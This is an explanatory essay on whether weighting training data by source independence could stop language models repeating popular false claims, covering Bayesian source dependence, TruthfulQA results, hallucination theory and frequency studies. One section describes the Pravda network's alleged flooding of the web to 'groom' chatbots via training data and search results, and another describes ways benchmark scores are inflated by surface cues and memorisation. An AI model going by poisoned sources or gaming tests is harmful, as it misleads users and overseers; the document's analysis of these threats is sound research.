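# Can training-data curation weigh the independence of sources, so that language models do not repeat popular false claims?

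## How does a repeated claim differ from an independently supported one?

Training-data curation means choosing which documents a language model learns from and how much each one counts. A language model is a program that predicts text, and is the core of chat systems such as ChatGPT and Claude. Developers train it on enormous amounts of text, much of it from the web, where people often copy one another. A false figure that one newspaper printed decades ago can appear on thousands of pages today because each writer took it from an earlier one. Counting pages cannot distinguish such a figure from a true one that appears on thousands of pages because many people checked it.

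Someone who wants models to repeat fewer popular false claims might therefore try to count a claim's origins, the places where it entered circulation. Whether this is feasible for all of a model's training text is partly an engineering question. It also depends on the logic of why the thousandth copy of a claim should count for less than a second, independent confirmation.

### How training turns frequency into probability

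Developers train a language model on a collection of text called a corpus, which for a large model contains trillions of words. In pretraining, the first and largest stage, the model receives one passage after another and assigns a probability to every possible next piece of text (a word or part of a word). An algorithm then adjusts the model's internal numbers so that the piece that actually came next would have had a higher probability. In post-training, developers train the model further on much smaller sets of example answers, and on ratings of its own answers, so that it responds to a question instead of merely continuing it.

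Developers also work on the corpus before pretraining. Deduplication removes repeated documents or passages. Weighting keeps a document but changes how often the model trains on it, or how much it counts in the training loss, which measures the model's prediction error. A developer might train a model on an encyclopaedia three times and on a large forum once.

The loss is where frequency comes in. For each piece of text it equals −ln q, where q is the probability that the model gave to the piece that came next. Take an invented corpus with a hundred sentences that begin "From the Moon, the Great Wall of China is". Ninety continue with "visible", which is false, and ten with "invisible". If nothing in the surrounding text tells the two groups apart, a model that gives "visible" the probability q has an average loss of

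−0.9 ln q − 0.1 ln(1 − q),

which is lowest at q = 0.9, where it comes to about 0.33. A model that gave 0.9 to the true continuation would have a loss of about 2.08, more than six times as high. Training would push it back towards the majority.

Real text is less uniform than this. An astronaut's memoir and a page of pub-quiz facts continue the sentence differently, and a model can learn the difference, so the relevant frequency is how often a continuation appears in a given kind of setting. Post-training can also change which continuation the model gives as an answer. But next-word prediction trains the model to match how often people say something, and the loss has no term for why they say it, so ninety sentences from ninety observers affect the model in the same way as ninety copies of one sentence.

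### What independence means

Two sources are independent about a claim when their errors are unrelated once the truth is given. Suppose the claim is false. If the news that one source asserts it anyway makes it no likelier that the other does, and if the same holds when the claim is true, the sources are independent. In symbols, with c for the claim:

P(Y asserts c | X asserts c, c is false) = P(Y asserts c | c is false),

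and likewise with "true" in place of "false".

A simpler definition of independence, under which X's opinion carries no information about Y's, would be useless, because accurate sources agree with each other just by being accurate. Barnett's *Belief Dependence* describes two students who each answer correctly five times out of six. At least one of them is wrong at most a third of the time, so they agree at least two-thirds of the time even if neither copies. Agreement alone therefore doesn't prove copying. Shared mistakes are better evidence of it, since the truth can't explain them. Sources can also be dependent without copying. In another of Barnett's cases, millions of people tell the sex of a chicken by the same rule of thumb, which is right 90% of the time. Their unanimous verdict deserves only 90% confidence, even though none of them took it from anyone else.

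Suppose every source is right 70% of the time about a yes-or-no claim, and the claim starts at even odds. By Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability on new evidence, each independent source that asserts the claim multiplies the odds in its favour by 0.7/0.3, or 7/3. One source therefore raises the probability to 0.70. Nine pages that copy that source leave the probability at 0.70, because they would have appeared whether the claim was true or false. Three independent sources multiply the odds by (7/3)³, or about 12.7, which raises the probability to about 0.93.

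Suppose ten pages that share one origin assert the claim, and three independent sources deny it. The odds for the claim are 7/3 × (3/7)³ = 9/49, a probability of about 0.16. A reader who treated all thirteen pages as independent would count seven more for the claim than against it and get odds of (7/3)⁷, a probability of about 0.997. A curator would make an equally large mistake in the other direction by treating ten separate investigations as one source, and would get 0.16 when the correct probability was 0.997.

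### Sources that are partly dependent

Most real sources fall somewhere between copies and strangers. Reporters at two newspapers interview different witnesses but start from the same press release, and so some of their errors coincide. A convenient measure for such cases is the effective number of sources, the number of fully independent sources that would carry as much evidence as the dependent ones at hand. If the errors of every pair among n sources have the correlation r, which is 0 for unrelated errors and 1 for identical ones, then

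effective number = n / (1 + (n − 1)r).

The formula comes from the variance of an average. For n measurements, each with variance s² and pairwise correlation r, the average has variance s²(1 + (n − 1)r)/n. The effective number is how many uncorrelated measurements would give an equally precise average. Survey statisticians use the same correction when they interview several households on one street, because those households resemble one another more than households drawn from the whole country.

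If 100 sources have errors that correlate at r = 0.3, their effective number is about 3.3. Adding another 100 such sources raises it by only about 0.04, because it can never exceed 1/r. When there are many sources, even slight dependence greatly reduces the effective number. For example, 10,000 pages whose errors correlate at 0.01 are equivalent to about 99 independent pages.

The formula is exact for averages of measurements but only a rough guide for yes-or-no claims, because the same correlation can arise in different ways. Suppose there is a 30% chance that a hundred pages all copy one origin and a 70% chance that they all investigate separately. The correlation between any two pages' errors is again 0.3. But if all hundred pages assert the claim, they almost certainly did not investigate separately, because a hundred independent sources that each err 30% of the time would almost never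 all agree. The pages then count as only one source, and the probability that the claim is true is 0.70, whereas 3.3 independent sources would raise it to about 0.94. So a curator who knew the average correlation between sites would also need some idea of how this particular claim spread to judge how much evidence the agreeing pages provide.

The advantage of independence holds beyond these toy numbers. In *The Epistemic Value of Expert Autonomy*, Dellsén proves a version of it for experts who influence one another to any degree. He compares two groups in which each member of one is as likely to accept a hypothesis as their counterpart in the other. The groups are also equally likely to accept the hypothesis unanimously if it is true. They differ only in dependence, which he measures as the probability that all members accept the hypothesis divided by the product of their individual probabilities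 of accepting it. Agreement in the less dependent group then makes the hypothesis more probable than agreement in the other group does. This is because the less dependent group is less likely to agree overall but just as likely to agree on a truth, so it must agree less often on falsehoods. Dellsén acknowledges that experts who make up their own minds will probably agree less often and take longer to do so.

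### Followers, and followers who choose

Philosophers have mostly discussed this question through the case of a layperson who hears experts disagree and wonders whether to side with the larger group. Goldman (2001), in *Experts*, thinks the numbers alone are a poor guide. If a guru's followers believe whatever he believes, their number doesn't make his view more credible. Similarly, a rumour heard from several people who all accepted the same story uncritically is no better supported than when the first person told it. Goldman is criticising a method of pooling opinions, due to Keith Lehrer and Carl Wagner, in which every person the hearer respects at all moves the hearer's opinion a little further. Under that method, a follower who copies the guru's beliefs moves the hearer's opinion as much as the guru does, and a page count treats a copied page in roughly the same way.

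The argument itself takes a few lines. Let H be a hypothesis, and let X and Y stand for the facts that two people believe it. The strength of their joint belief as evidence is the ratio of its probability if H is true to its probability if H is false, and the rules of probability split that ratio in two:

P(X and Y | H) / P(X and Y | not H) = [P(X | H) / P(X | not H)] × [P(Y | X, H) / P(Y | X, not H)].

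The first factor measures how strongly X's belief alone supports H, and the second measures what Y's belief adds. If Y follows X blindly, both probabilities in the second factor are 1, so the factor is 1 and Y's belief adds nothing. Goldman then drops the assumption that Y is certain to follow X. The chance might be 0.80 or 0.40, but the factor is still 1 as long as that chance is the same whether H is true or false. He calls a person who follows X in this way a non-discriminating reflector.

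A source can add no evidence even if it doesn't copy others exactly. Barnett imagines a student who copies his neighbour's answer unless a die shows a six, in which case he writes down the opposite. The student often disagrees with his neighbour and, if the neighbour is good, is right more often than wrong. But anyone who already knows the neighbour's answer learns only how the die fell from the student's. The same is true of a page that introduces random errors into what it copies, so differences between retellings are no sign of new evidence. Another student in Barnett's paper polls three friends who work separately and adopts the majority answer. If each friend is right 70% of the time, she is right about 78% of the time, but her answer adds nothing for someone who has already counted her friends' answers. A source's accuracy is therefore separate from how much it adds to other sources.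 A good digest of the literature may be the best single thing to read, but it deserves no extra weight if the work it summarises has already been counted.

On Goldman's account, Y's belief adds evidence for H only if Y is more likely to agree with X when H is true than when it is false. Y can meet this condition by not relying on X at all, as a second eyewitness does, or a laboratory that runs its own experiment. Y can also meet it by starting from X's reasons, looking for flaws that X overlooked, and agreeing only after finding none. Barnett considers a copier who has a 50% chance of catching a mistake. If his source is right 70% of the time and he never changes a right answer to a wrong one, his agreement doubles the odds that the claim is true, which raises its probability from 0.70 to about 0.82. A second, equally reliable source that worked from scratch would raise it to about 0.84.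 Careful repetition can therefore provide almost as much evidence as a new independent source, and a rule that gave every derived page zero weight would discard this evidence.

In *When experts disagree*, Coady (2007) grants that going by the numbers is often a bad idea, but argues that dependent opinions can sometimes add something and that Goldman's proof relies on an illegitimate assumption. Alves and Posselt, in *Desacordo e deferência a especialistas*, a Portuguese-language survey of the exchange, identify it as the assumption that the hearer's probability for the claim does not change on learning that Y agrees with X. That probability can change, however. Suppose a listener hears a weather forecast and then finds that sensible neighbours, who know the forecaster's record, rely on him. Although the neighbours cannot predict the weather, they may be good at telling who can, which Coady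 calls meta-expertise. Their reliance is then a reason to trust the forecast more.

An example with invented numbers shows where Coady and Goldman disagree. Suppose the listener thinks the forecaster is equally likely to be a good one, who is right 90% of the time, or a guesser, who is right 50% of the time. The listener then gives the forecast a 70% chance of being correct. A neighbour has an 80% chance of relying on a good forecaster and a 20% chance of relying on a guesser. When the neighbour relies on this forecaster, the listener's probability that he is good rises from 50% to 80%, and the probability that the forecast is correct rises from 70% to 82%. Coady is therefore right that a follower who never looked at the sky can add evidence. But the neighbour is also more likely to concur when the forecast is correct (about 59%) than when it is wrong (30%), because a correct forecast is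 more likely to have come from a good forecaster. From the listener's point of view, the neighbour therefore meets Goldman's condition and is not a non-discriminating reflector. The algebra still holds, and the disagreement is over how many actual followers are like the guru's disciples and how many are like the neighbour.

Even a thousand discerning followers could at most convince the listener that the forecaster is a good one, which would raise the probability that the forecast is right to 0.90. Three ordinary independent sources that agree, each right 70% of the time, would raise it to 0.93.

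Barnett adds the qualification that Y's agreement with X is no further evidence if someone with the relevant background could have predicted in advance, with certainty, that Y would agree once X had spoken. Suppose a student vets his neighbour, finds her reliable and copies her exam answer. His vetting supports her answer, but his copying adds nothing. If he had fallen ill and missed the exam, his good opinion of her would have been equally good evidence. By the same reasoning, a health website that decides to trust a medical journal and then repeats five hundred of its findings has supplied only one judgement, about the journal, unless its editors weigh each finding individually.

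The strength of the argument for followers depends on what they select for. Alexandra (2014), in *What to Believe Now*, a review of the book of the same name in which Coady develops his view, finds the argument persuasive for climate science. Even if most climate scientists accepted the human cause of warming on the word of a few colleagues, they are well placed to recognise competent work in their field, so a layperson has good reason to side with them. Alexandra is not persuaded when the same reasoning is extended to rumours. Coady holds that a rumour generally becomes more credible as it spreads, because each teller drops the stories that seem implausible. But what seems plausible to a group depends on what its members already believe, so tellers who share a prejudice will choose to repeat the same false stories that suit it. The review gives the example of the medieval slander that Jews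 murdered Christian children, which was no better supported for having spread widely among people disposed to believe it.

The review does cite research in which workplace rumours tended to be accurate and to become more accurate as they spread. Alexandra attributes this to the setting, where the people involved have a stake in the truth, several hold relevant information, and everybody knows who is unreliable. Each of these makes a person more likely to pass on a true story than a false one, which is what Goldman's condition requires. An anonymous page that reposts a striking claim for strangers often lacks all three, and in that case its agreement with the page it copied adds little or no evidence for the claim.

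## Do language models repeat popular misconceptions?

Language models do repeat popular misconceptions, though today's best models seem to repeat them much less than the models of 2021 did. Researchers can't say exactly how much less, because the standard test has become hard to interpret. Models also give many false answers unrelated to repeated claims, and counting a claim's independent sources would not prevent those.

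### Three kinds of false answer

Researchers asked GPT-3, a model that OpenAI released in 2020, what happens to people who crack their knuckles a lot. It answered that they may develop arthritis. Knuckle cracking doesn't cause arthritis, but many people believe it does, and many texts repeat the claim. *TruthfulQA* (Lin, Hilton and Evans, 2021) calls such an answer an imitative falsehood, a false answer that the training text makes likely. The paper contrasts it with GPT-3's answer to 1241 × 123, which was 14812. The correct product is 152,643, and the wrong answer doesn't come from a popular belief. A model that learns its training text better should get more multiplications right, but it may also produce more imitative falsehoods.

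Other false answers are inventions. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked DeepSeek-V3 for Adam Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. On three attempts it gave 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, although the birthday is in autumn. A misconception tends to come back in the same form each time, so these varying dates look like guesses about something on which the corpus contained little or nothing.

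A chatbot with a search engine can also pick up a falsehood from a page it reads while answering. If the page is newer than the model's training data, curating that data could not have caught the falsehood.

Weighting a corpus by independent sources bears directly only on imitative falsehoods. A model that avoids one kind of error may still make another. Roig (2025), in *Scalable and Reliable Evaluation of AI Knowledge Retrieval Systems*, questioned 33 models about business documents generated from a database of made-up facts, so the correct answers were known in advance. Some models that were very good at finding facts in the documents still invented facts that the documents didn't contain.

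### What TruthfulQA found in 2021

TruthfulQA is a set of 817 questions in 38 categories, including health, law, finance and politics. Lin and colleagues first wrote questions that some people would answer falsely, tried them on the largest version of GPT-3, and threw out those it consistently got right, which left 437. They then used what they had learned to write another 380, which they did not try on the model first.

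An answer counts as truthful if it asserts nothing false, so "No comment" is always truthful. Lin and colleagues therefore also judged whether each answer was informative. The best model, GPT-3 with a prompt that encouraged truthfulness, answered 58% of the questions truthfully, compared with 94% for a human participant. Only 21% of the model's answers were both true and informative, compared with 87% of the participant's. The human figures come from one person, who answered 250 of the questions with internet access. More than half of the questions were ones GPT-3 had already had trouble with, so its results don't estimate how often it erred in ordinary use.

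More surprisingly, larger models did worse. The table gives percentages for four sizes of GPT-3 with the same standard prompt. Size is the number of parameters, the internal numbers that training adjusts. The last column is the difference between the two before it.

| Size of GPT-3 | True | Informative | True and informative | False and informative |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 350 million | 37.0 | 72.7 | 14.2 | 58.5 |
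| 1.3 billion | 31.9 | 86.3 | 19.3 | 67.0 |
| 6.7 billion | 23.6 | 95.5 | 19.3 | 76.2 |
| 175 billion | 20.4 | 97.6 | 18.2 | 79.4 |

Truthfulness declined with model size partly because the small models often gave answers with no substance. For the question of what happens if you smash a mirror, the smallest model's answer was that a mirror is a piece of glass that reflects light, while the largest model's answer was seven years of bad luck. The share of answers that were both true and informative even rose slightly with size. But evasion can't explain the whole decline, because the larger models also did worse when Lin and colleagues compared the probabilities each model gave to a fixed set of true and false answers, where replying "No comment" wasn't an option.

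Lin and colleagues tested whether odd wording in the questions had confused large models. They changed one to three words in each question to turn it into ordinary trivia, and larger models did better than smaller ones on the altered questions. Paraphrasing the original questions made little difference to the scores. Scores also fell with size in GPT-Neo/J, a model family that was not used to select the questions, from 43.6% true answers at 125 million parameters to 26.8% at 6 billion. On the 380 questions that the researchers had not tried on GPT-3 beforehand, its largest version again scored below its smallest.

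This is good evidence that the models had learned the false answers from text, but weaker evidence that repetition was the cause, because none of these checks measures how often a claim appears in the corpus. Experiments that vary the number of repetitions test that more directly. Some of the questions also concern fiction or the model itself. When GPT-3 recommended inviting a vampire in and staking it as a defense, the advice probably came from stories whose writers weren't presenting it as fact. A curator who counted the origins of factual claims would have no reason to remove those stories.

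### How later models changed the result

The decline with size soon disappeared in models whose developers did more than scale up pretraining. Lin and colleagues added results for four such models to a later version of their paper. Anthropic trained its model to behave as if every conversation began with a prompt encouraging helpful, honest and harmless answers. OpenAI trained InstructGPT on people's preferences between answers and gave WebGPT a browser. Gopher's developers filtered its corpus more heavily in favour of high-quality, scientific sources. All four models did better than GPT-3 but still much worse than the human participant.

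The Anthropic result comes closest to a controlled comparison. Without the extra training, the model got worse with size, as GPT-3 had, but with it the largest versions improved again. The models with and without the extra training had the same pretraining, so a better corpus cannot explain the improvement. Gopher is the only one of the four in which the main change was to the corpus, but it differed from GPT-3 in too many other ways to credit its result to the filtering.

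Progress on the multiple-choice version of TruthfulQA was slow at first. A straight-line extrapolation from three sizes of InstructGPT implied that a model with 10²⁰ parameters would score only 48%, against 95% for a person. Lin and colleagues correctly expected faster progress. *New, improved multiple-choice TruthfulQA* (Lin, Chua and Evans, January 2025) found that the most capable models often scored highest. Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet did best and was probably close to human level, although nobody had measured how people do on the new version of the test. All the open models tested, whose parameters anyone can download, had room for improvement.

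Even base models, which have been pretrained but not post-trained, now seemed to improve with size. Lin, Chua and Evans were unsure whether this would hold when models write their own answers. Base models scored well below chat models of the same general ability, which suggests that post-training makes a substantial difference to truthfulness. Kalai and colleagues likewise cite work in which several post-training methods reduced errors that include conspiracy theories and common misconceptions.

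Anyone arguing for weighting the corpus therefore has to show that it would improve on post-training, which has already reduced the problem a good deal. It may, since Lin, Chua and Evans note that post-training does not make models perfectly truthful. They also point out that developers may have targeted TruthfulQA or similar questions, so a model could score well and still repeat misconceptions that the benchmark leaves out.

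### Contamination and surface cues

Many researchers have used TruthfulQA as a multiple-choice test, which is easier to mark than written answers. In *Gaming TruthfulQA* (2025), Alex Turner and Mark Kurzeja showed that simple test-taking tricks could in theory score 79.6% on the original version without seeing the questions. For instance, several wrong options were often paraphrases of one another, so a test-taker could rule them out and choose the one that differed.

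Lin, Chua and Evans responded with a version that offers one correct and one incorrect answer to each question. They doubted that models had exploited the weakness, because nearly all models scored higher on the new version than on the old one, where exploiting the extra options should have helped them. This is weak evidence, because random guessing is right half the time with two options and at most a fifth of the time with the original five or six.

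The new version is also flawed, because the wording of an answer gives clues to whether it is correct. In *Judging by the Cover*, Namjoo, Ogasawara and colleagues (2026) gave a simple statistical classifier six facts about each answer: whether it opens with a negation, how many negations it contains, how much it hedges, its length in words, the average length of its words and how varied they are. Without seeing the questions, the classifier told correct answers from incorrect ones 68.9% of the time. Most of its advantage over chance came from negation. The word "no" appears in 195 correct answers and 49 incorrect ones, and "nothing" appears in 61 correct answers and no incorrect ones. Without the negation cues, the classifier's accuracy falls to 58.2%.

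To some extent this is unavoidable, because the right answer to a question about a popular misconception will often be a denial. But a model that learned to prefer denials would score well without knowing the facts. Namjoo and colleagues also cite an experiment in which a small language model, trained to choose between the answers without seeing the question, reached 83%. That figure is harder to interpret, because a language model may recognise a true answer from what it knows about the subject.

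Namjoo and colleagues reduced the problem by removing the pairs of answers that contributed most to it. They kept 476 of the 790 pairs, and on these the six cues give an accuracy of only 52.2%. The ranking of 14 open models was similar on the full and cleaned sets (rank correlation 0.915), so the cues probably don't explain most of the differences between those models, though they could still have raised every model's score.

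The researchers also had a language model, Claude Opus 4.5, write new pairs in which the false answer has the negations and hedges and the true one is a plain assertion. A second model and the researchers checked the answers, which left 131 pairs. The researchers then trained classifiers on language models' internal representations of TruthfulQA's answers. A classifier built on Llama-3.2-3B chose the true answer in 27% of the new pairs after training on the full benchmark and in 45% after training on the cleaned set. Guessing would give 50%, so the classifier had learned from the full benchmark to go by style, and cleaning only partly fixed this. The experiment tests classifiers and does not show that chatbots rely on the same cues when they answer people.

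A model may also score high because the benchmark's questions and answers were in its training data, which is called contamination. One test for this blanks out a wrong option in a multiple-choice question and asks the model to supply it. A model that has never seen the question is unlikely to reproduce the option's exact wording. *The Emperor's New Clothes in Benchmarking?* (2025) uses this test, counts any score above 0.4 as contamination, and classes Google's gemma-7b as contaminated on TruthfulQA. Llama-3.2-1B scored 0.03.

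In *Fine-Grained Benchmark Generation for Comprehensive Evaluation of Foundation Models* (2026), the more recent models Gemini 3.1 Pro, Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 all correctly guessed missing answer options far more often on existing public benchmarks in machine learning and finance than on newly generated questions. TruthfulQA was not one of those benchmarks, but it has been public since 2021 and is at least as exposed to memorisation. A model that has memorised TruthfulQA's answers may get its questions right and still repeat other misconceptions.

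We cannot tell from these results how often the newest models repeat popular misconceptions. The strongest model with a TruthfulQA result among them is Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and the 14 models that Namjoo and colleagues ranked are all small or old by current standards. One public leaderboard ranked Granite 3.3 8B Instruct first in May 2026, with 66.9%. It is a small model, so the leaderboard probably omits the strongest ones.

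### Falsehoods from the Pravda network

In March 2025, NewsGuard, a company that tracks misinformation, reported that chatbots had repeated false claims from the Pravda network, a group of Kremlin-linked websites, in 33% of their answers to relevant questions. NewsGuard suspected an attempt to "groom" language models by filling the web with false claims so that they would enter training data or the search results that chatbots read.

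*LLMs grooming or data voids?*, a study in the Harvard Kennedy School Misinformation Review, disputes this. It criticises NewsGuard for not publishing its full set of prompts or its rules for classifying answers. It also objects that the prompts were obscure and designed to get past safety filters, and that NewsGuard grouped answers that identified a claim as disinformation with answers that endorsed it.

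The Harvard Review researchers ran their own test on 22 April 2025, using 13 prompts. Five came from NewsGuard's report, three concerned broad claims that reputable media had widely debunked, and five concerned details so specific that nobody had debunked them. The researchers put every prompt to ChatGPT-4o, Copilot, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Grok-2, four times from Manchester and four times from Bern. They classified the 416 answers by hand.

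Only 21 answers, or 5%, supported a false claim. Gemini gave about two-thirds of these. The chatbots cited a Pravda site in 34 answers (8%), mostly from Copilot. Only four of the 34 used the site to support a false claim. Most of the others warned that the claim was unverified or linked it to disinformation, but about a third presented the Pravda site as one side of "conflicting reports".

The choice of prompts doesn't seem to explain the gap between 5% and 33%. NewsGuard's five prompts produced 160 of the answers, so even if all 21 supporting answers had come from them, the rate for those prompts would have been only 13%. The gap could come from NewsGuard's other prompts, the chatbots it tested, changes to the chatbots between the two tests, or the way answers were classified. Outsiders can't tell which without NewsGuard's full materials.

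The 5% is also less precise than it would be with 416 independent answers. When the researchers repeated a prompt, ChatGPT-4o, Copilot and Grok-2 changed their verdict on the false claim only 3–4% of the time on average, so most repetitions added little information. The effective sample size is probably closer to 52, the number of combinations of chatbot and prompt, and those include only 13 prompts.

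The researchers attribute the falsehoods to "data voids", topics on which reliable sources have published little, so a search returns whatever exists. All 34 citations of Pravda sites came in response to NewsGuard's prompts or the very specific ones, and none came from the three broad ones. The researchers argue that if grooming had worked, citations would have appeared across all the prompts. But a propagandist who floods the web would also succeed most on topics nobody else has written about, so the pattern fits both explanations. The researchers acknowledge that someone can create a data void on purpose.

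The results do count against the stronger fear that the network can override good reporting on well-covered subjects. They are weaker evidence about training data, because these chatbots could search the web. A link to a Pravda site suggests that the chatbot found the page while answering, but an answer without a link may come from a search or from training data. The researchers doubt that the chatbots made the claims up, because several chatbots supported the same false claims in response to the same prompts. These shared mistakes suggest a common source, but it could be a page in the search results or a document in several companies' training corpora.

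### Errors that a perfect corpus would leave

Kalai and colleagues prove that a model trained on a corpus free of false statements would still produce falsehoods if it matched the statistics of its training text well. They prove this by comparing the task of generating statements with the easier task of judging whether a given statement is valid.

Let V be the set of valid statements and E the set of plausible but false ones, with |V| and |E| for their sizes. The training text is a sample from a distribution that contains only valid statements. The model assigns a probability to every statement, and its error rate, err, is the total probability that it assigns to the false ones. To turn the model into a judge, accept a statement if the model gives it a probability above 1/|E| and reject it otherwise. Then test this judge on a mixture, half of it drawn from the training distribution and half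 drawn at random from E. If the judge is wrong in a share err_judge of cases, then

err ≥ 2 × err_judge − |V|/|E| − δ,

where δ is the difference between the probability that the model gives to all accepted statements together and the probability that those statements have in the training distribution. Kalai and colleagues argue that δ is small after ordinary pretraining.

To prove the bound, suppose the judge accepts a fraction a of the false statements. Each accepted statement has a probability above 1/|E|, so together these false statements receive at least a of the model's probability. Suppose the judge also rejects valid statements that make up a fraction b of the training distribution. Then the model must give the rejected statements a total probability of at least b − δ. Each rejected statement has a probability of at most 1/|E|, so the valid ones account for at most |V|/|E| of this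 total, and the rest must fall on false statements. Adding the two amounts of probability on false statements gives err ≥ a + b − |V|/|E| − δ, where a + b is twice the judge's error rate.

For example, a question about a person's birthday has one true answer and 364 false ones, leaving out leap years. If the corpus contains nothing about the person, the model may give each date a probability of 1/365. This is below 1/364, so the judge rejects every date, including the true one. With a = 0, b = 1 and δ = 0, the formula gives an error rate of at least 1 − 1/364, or about 99.7%. The model's actual error rate is 364/365, also about 99.7%.

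The result matters most for facts that follow no pattern, such as birthdays, since a model can't work out one birthday from others. Kalai and colleagues derive a rough minimum error rate for such facts from the corpus. If 20% of the birthdays in the pretraining data appear exactly once, a base model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong. The reasoning comes from Good–Turing estimation, which uses the share of items seen once to estimate how much remains unseen.

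A model can avoid these errors by answering "I don't know". Pretraining doesn't reward this, because most texts that mention a birthday state it, and a model that always declined would predict those texts poorly. Post-training could teach a model to decline, but Kalai and colleagues argue that the usual benchmarks discourage it. Most of them give one point for a correct answer and none for a wrong answer or "I don't know", so a guess with a 1 in 365 chance of being right has a higher expected score than declining.

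Weighting sources by their independence could reduce popular misconceptions, because a corpus often contains the correction as well as the mistake, and a curator can change how much each counts. It cannot supply a fact that the corpus doesn't contain, such as a person's birthday. Kalai and colleagues expect error rates to be higher still when the training data contain falsehoods, so curation could bring errors down towards the level that their theorem allows. Going below that level would take more text about rare facts or a model trained to say when it doesn't know.

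## Does repetition in the training data cause the error?

The TruthfulQA results did not establish whether repetition causes imitative falsehoods. Other researchers have counted documents in real corpora or built small corpora in which they controlled the counts. Their experiments suggest that repetition does cause such errors. The strength of the effect depends on how many other texts give the correct answer and whether the mistaken texts all make the same mistake.

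### How often a fact appears

It is well established that language models recall a fact more reliably when it appears more often in their training data. In *Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge*, Kandpal, Deng and colleagues (2022) counted the documents in several models' training corpora that were relevant to each of a set of trivia questions. For the question of where Dante was born, they counted every document that mentioned both Dante and Florence. BLOOM-176B, a 176-billion-parameter model with a public corpus, answered about 25% of questions correctly when there were around ten relevant documents, and more than 55% when there were around 10,000.

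Questions about rare facts do not seem to be harder in themselves, since people who answered a similar set with background text in front of them did best on the rarest facts, where the models did worst. Kandpal and colleagues also tested the link by experiment. They trained a 4.8-billion-parameter model on C4, a large collection of web pages. They then chose 100 questions from each band of frequency, deleted every document relevant to them (about 30% of C4), and trained a second model on the rest. The second model did much worse on the questions that had originally had many relevant documents. The deletion made little difference on questions with few, because both models did badly on those.

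The counts are rough. When the researchers read one document counted as relevant for each of 300 questions, 33% of the documents contained enough information to answer the question and another 27% contained some relevant information.

Later work found a similar pattern in newer models. Smith, Shock and colleagues (2026), in *Predictable Confabulations*, asked 38 models for ten scholarly references on each of 24 topics and checked the roughly 8,900 results against bibliographic databases. Some topics had millions of published works and others fewer than 50. For 16 models from four families, the researchers fitted the formula

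quality = σ(α log₁₀ P + β log₁₀ S + γ).

P is the model's number of parameters, S is the number of published works on the topic, and α, β and γ are constants the researchers fitted to the results. The function σ is an S-shaped curve that keeps the quality score between 0 and 1. Together, model size and topic frequency explain 60% of the variation in quality.

The score depends on the logarithm of S, the number of scholarly works on a topic, so going from 10 works to 100 raises it about as much as going from 1,000 to 10,000. In the middle of the range, each tenfold increase raises the score by about 0.08, so halving the number of works would lower it by only about 0.02. If popular falsehoods follow the same curve, a curator would have to remove most copies of one to make a noticeable difference. This is only suggestive, because S does not measure how often a single fact is repeated in the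 corpus. As Smith and colleagues acknowledge, a topic with more works also has more facts to learn.

Neither study shows what happens when documents conflict. Suppose 1,000 documents give the right year for a battle and 5,000 give the same wrong year. Kandpal and colleagues' method would count 1,000 relevant documents, because it searches only for the right answer. The count would be the same if no document gave a wrong year. Yet a model that matched the frequencies in its corpus would give the right year a probability of about 17% in the first case and nearly 100% in the second. The deletion experiment has the same limitation, because it removed support for the right answer without adding support for a wrong one. A curator could not adapt the counting method to falsehoods just by searching for the wrong answer, because a page that debunks a claim usually mentions the same names as a page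 that asserts it.

Corpora resemble one another in which facts they cover most, so combining them may not bring in independent support. Kandpal and colleagues ranked trivia questions by their number of relevant documents in each of five corpora, including Wikipedia and C4. The rank correlations between corpora ranged from 0.87 to 0.97. Adding another web corpus will therefore mostly add text about facts that were already common.

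### One right answer and one wrong one

A researcher can test how a model handles conflicting claims by writing its training corpus. Krestnikov (2026), in *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training*, trained small models on mathematical problems with worked solutions. Each of 5,000 problems appeared twice, once with a right solution and once with a wrong one. The models were trained from scratch, so they could not draw on mathematical knowledge from other data.

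Krestnikov made two versions of this corpus. In the first, the wrong solutions contained random slips, such as simplifying 6x + 15 − 4x to 2x + 11. In the second, the errors were coherent, meaning that the wrong solutions to each type of problem all followed one false rule, such as a(b + c) = ab + c. Both versions had equal numbers of right and wrong solutions in the same format.

The usual way to test such a model is to compare the probability it gives to the right answer with the probability it gives to one wrong answer. This test favours the right answer whenever there are several wrong ones. For example, a model that has seen right and wrong solutions equally often, and reproduces those frequencies, gives the right answer a probability of 50%. If it has not memorised which error went with which problem, it may spread the other 50% over twelve possible errors, at about 4% each. The right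 answer is then about twelve times as probable as any one wrong answer, although the model has no tendency to favour truth. Krestnikov calls this mass splitting.

The alternative is to add up all the wrong answers that the program generating the errors could have produced:

share = P(correct) / [P(correct) + P(false₁) + P(false₂) + …].

A model that only reproduces frequencies now scores 50% no matter how many wrong answers there are. The table gives the results in percent, averaged over four training runs. For the last column, Krestnikov kept only problems whose right and wrong solutions had the same length, because a model tends to give shorter text a higher probability.

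| Parameters | Varied errors: pairs won by the right answer | Varied errors: share | One false rule: share | One false rule: share, equal length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3.5 million | 71.7 | 18.6 | 43.5 | 46.7 |
| 12 million | 84.1 | 31.6 | 45.8 | 48.3 |
| 26 million | 89.2 | 44.1 | 46.4 | 48.1 |
| 86 million | 87.4 | 59.0 | 48.8 | 49.3 |

At 86 million parameters, the right answer has a modest advantage over varied errors, 9 points above the 50% mark. In the pairwise test, the advantage is 37 points. When the errors all follow one false rule, the right answer has no advantage at any model size. It does slightly worse, but most of that gap disappears when the solutions have equal lengths.

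Small models also give some probability to answers that never appeared in training, so their very low shares don't mean that they favoured falsehood. In a related test, Krestnikov trained models on a corpus with no false rule. The model with 86 million parameters gave the right answers 99.7% of the probability, but the one with 3.5 million gave them only 64.1%.

Krestnikov's original explanation, which gave the paper its title, was that training rewards compression. A model can learn one correct rule that covers thousands of right answers, but it must store unrelated errors one by one, so the more complicated the falsehood, the more strongly training should favour the truth. The first version of the paper supported this with an experiment in which each wrong solution followed one of several false rules, chosen at random. In pairwise tests, the right answer won 47% of the time with one false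 rule, 79% with two and 90% with ten. But the right answer's share of the probability was 47.9% with one rule, 47.8% with two and 38.7% with ten, so mass splitting had produced the whole apparent effect.

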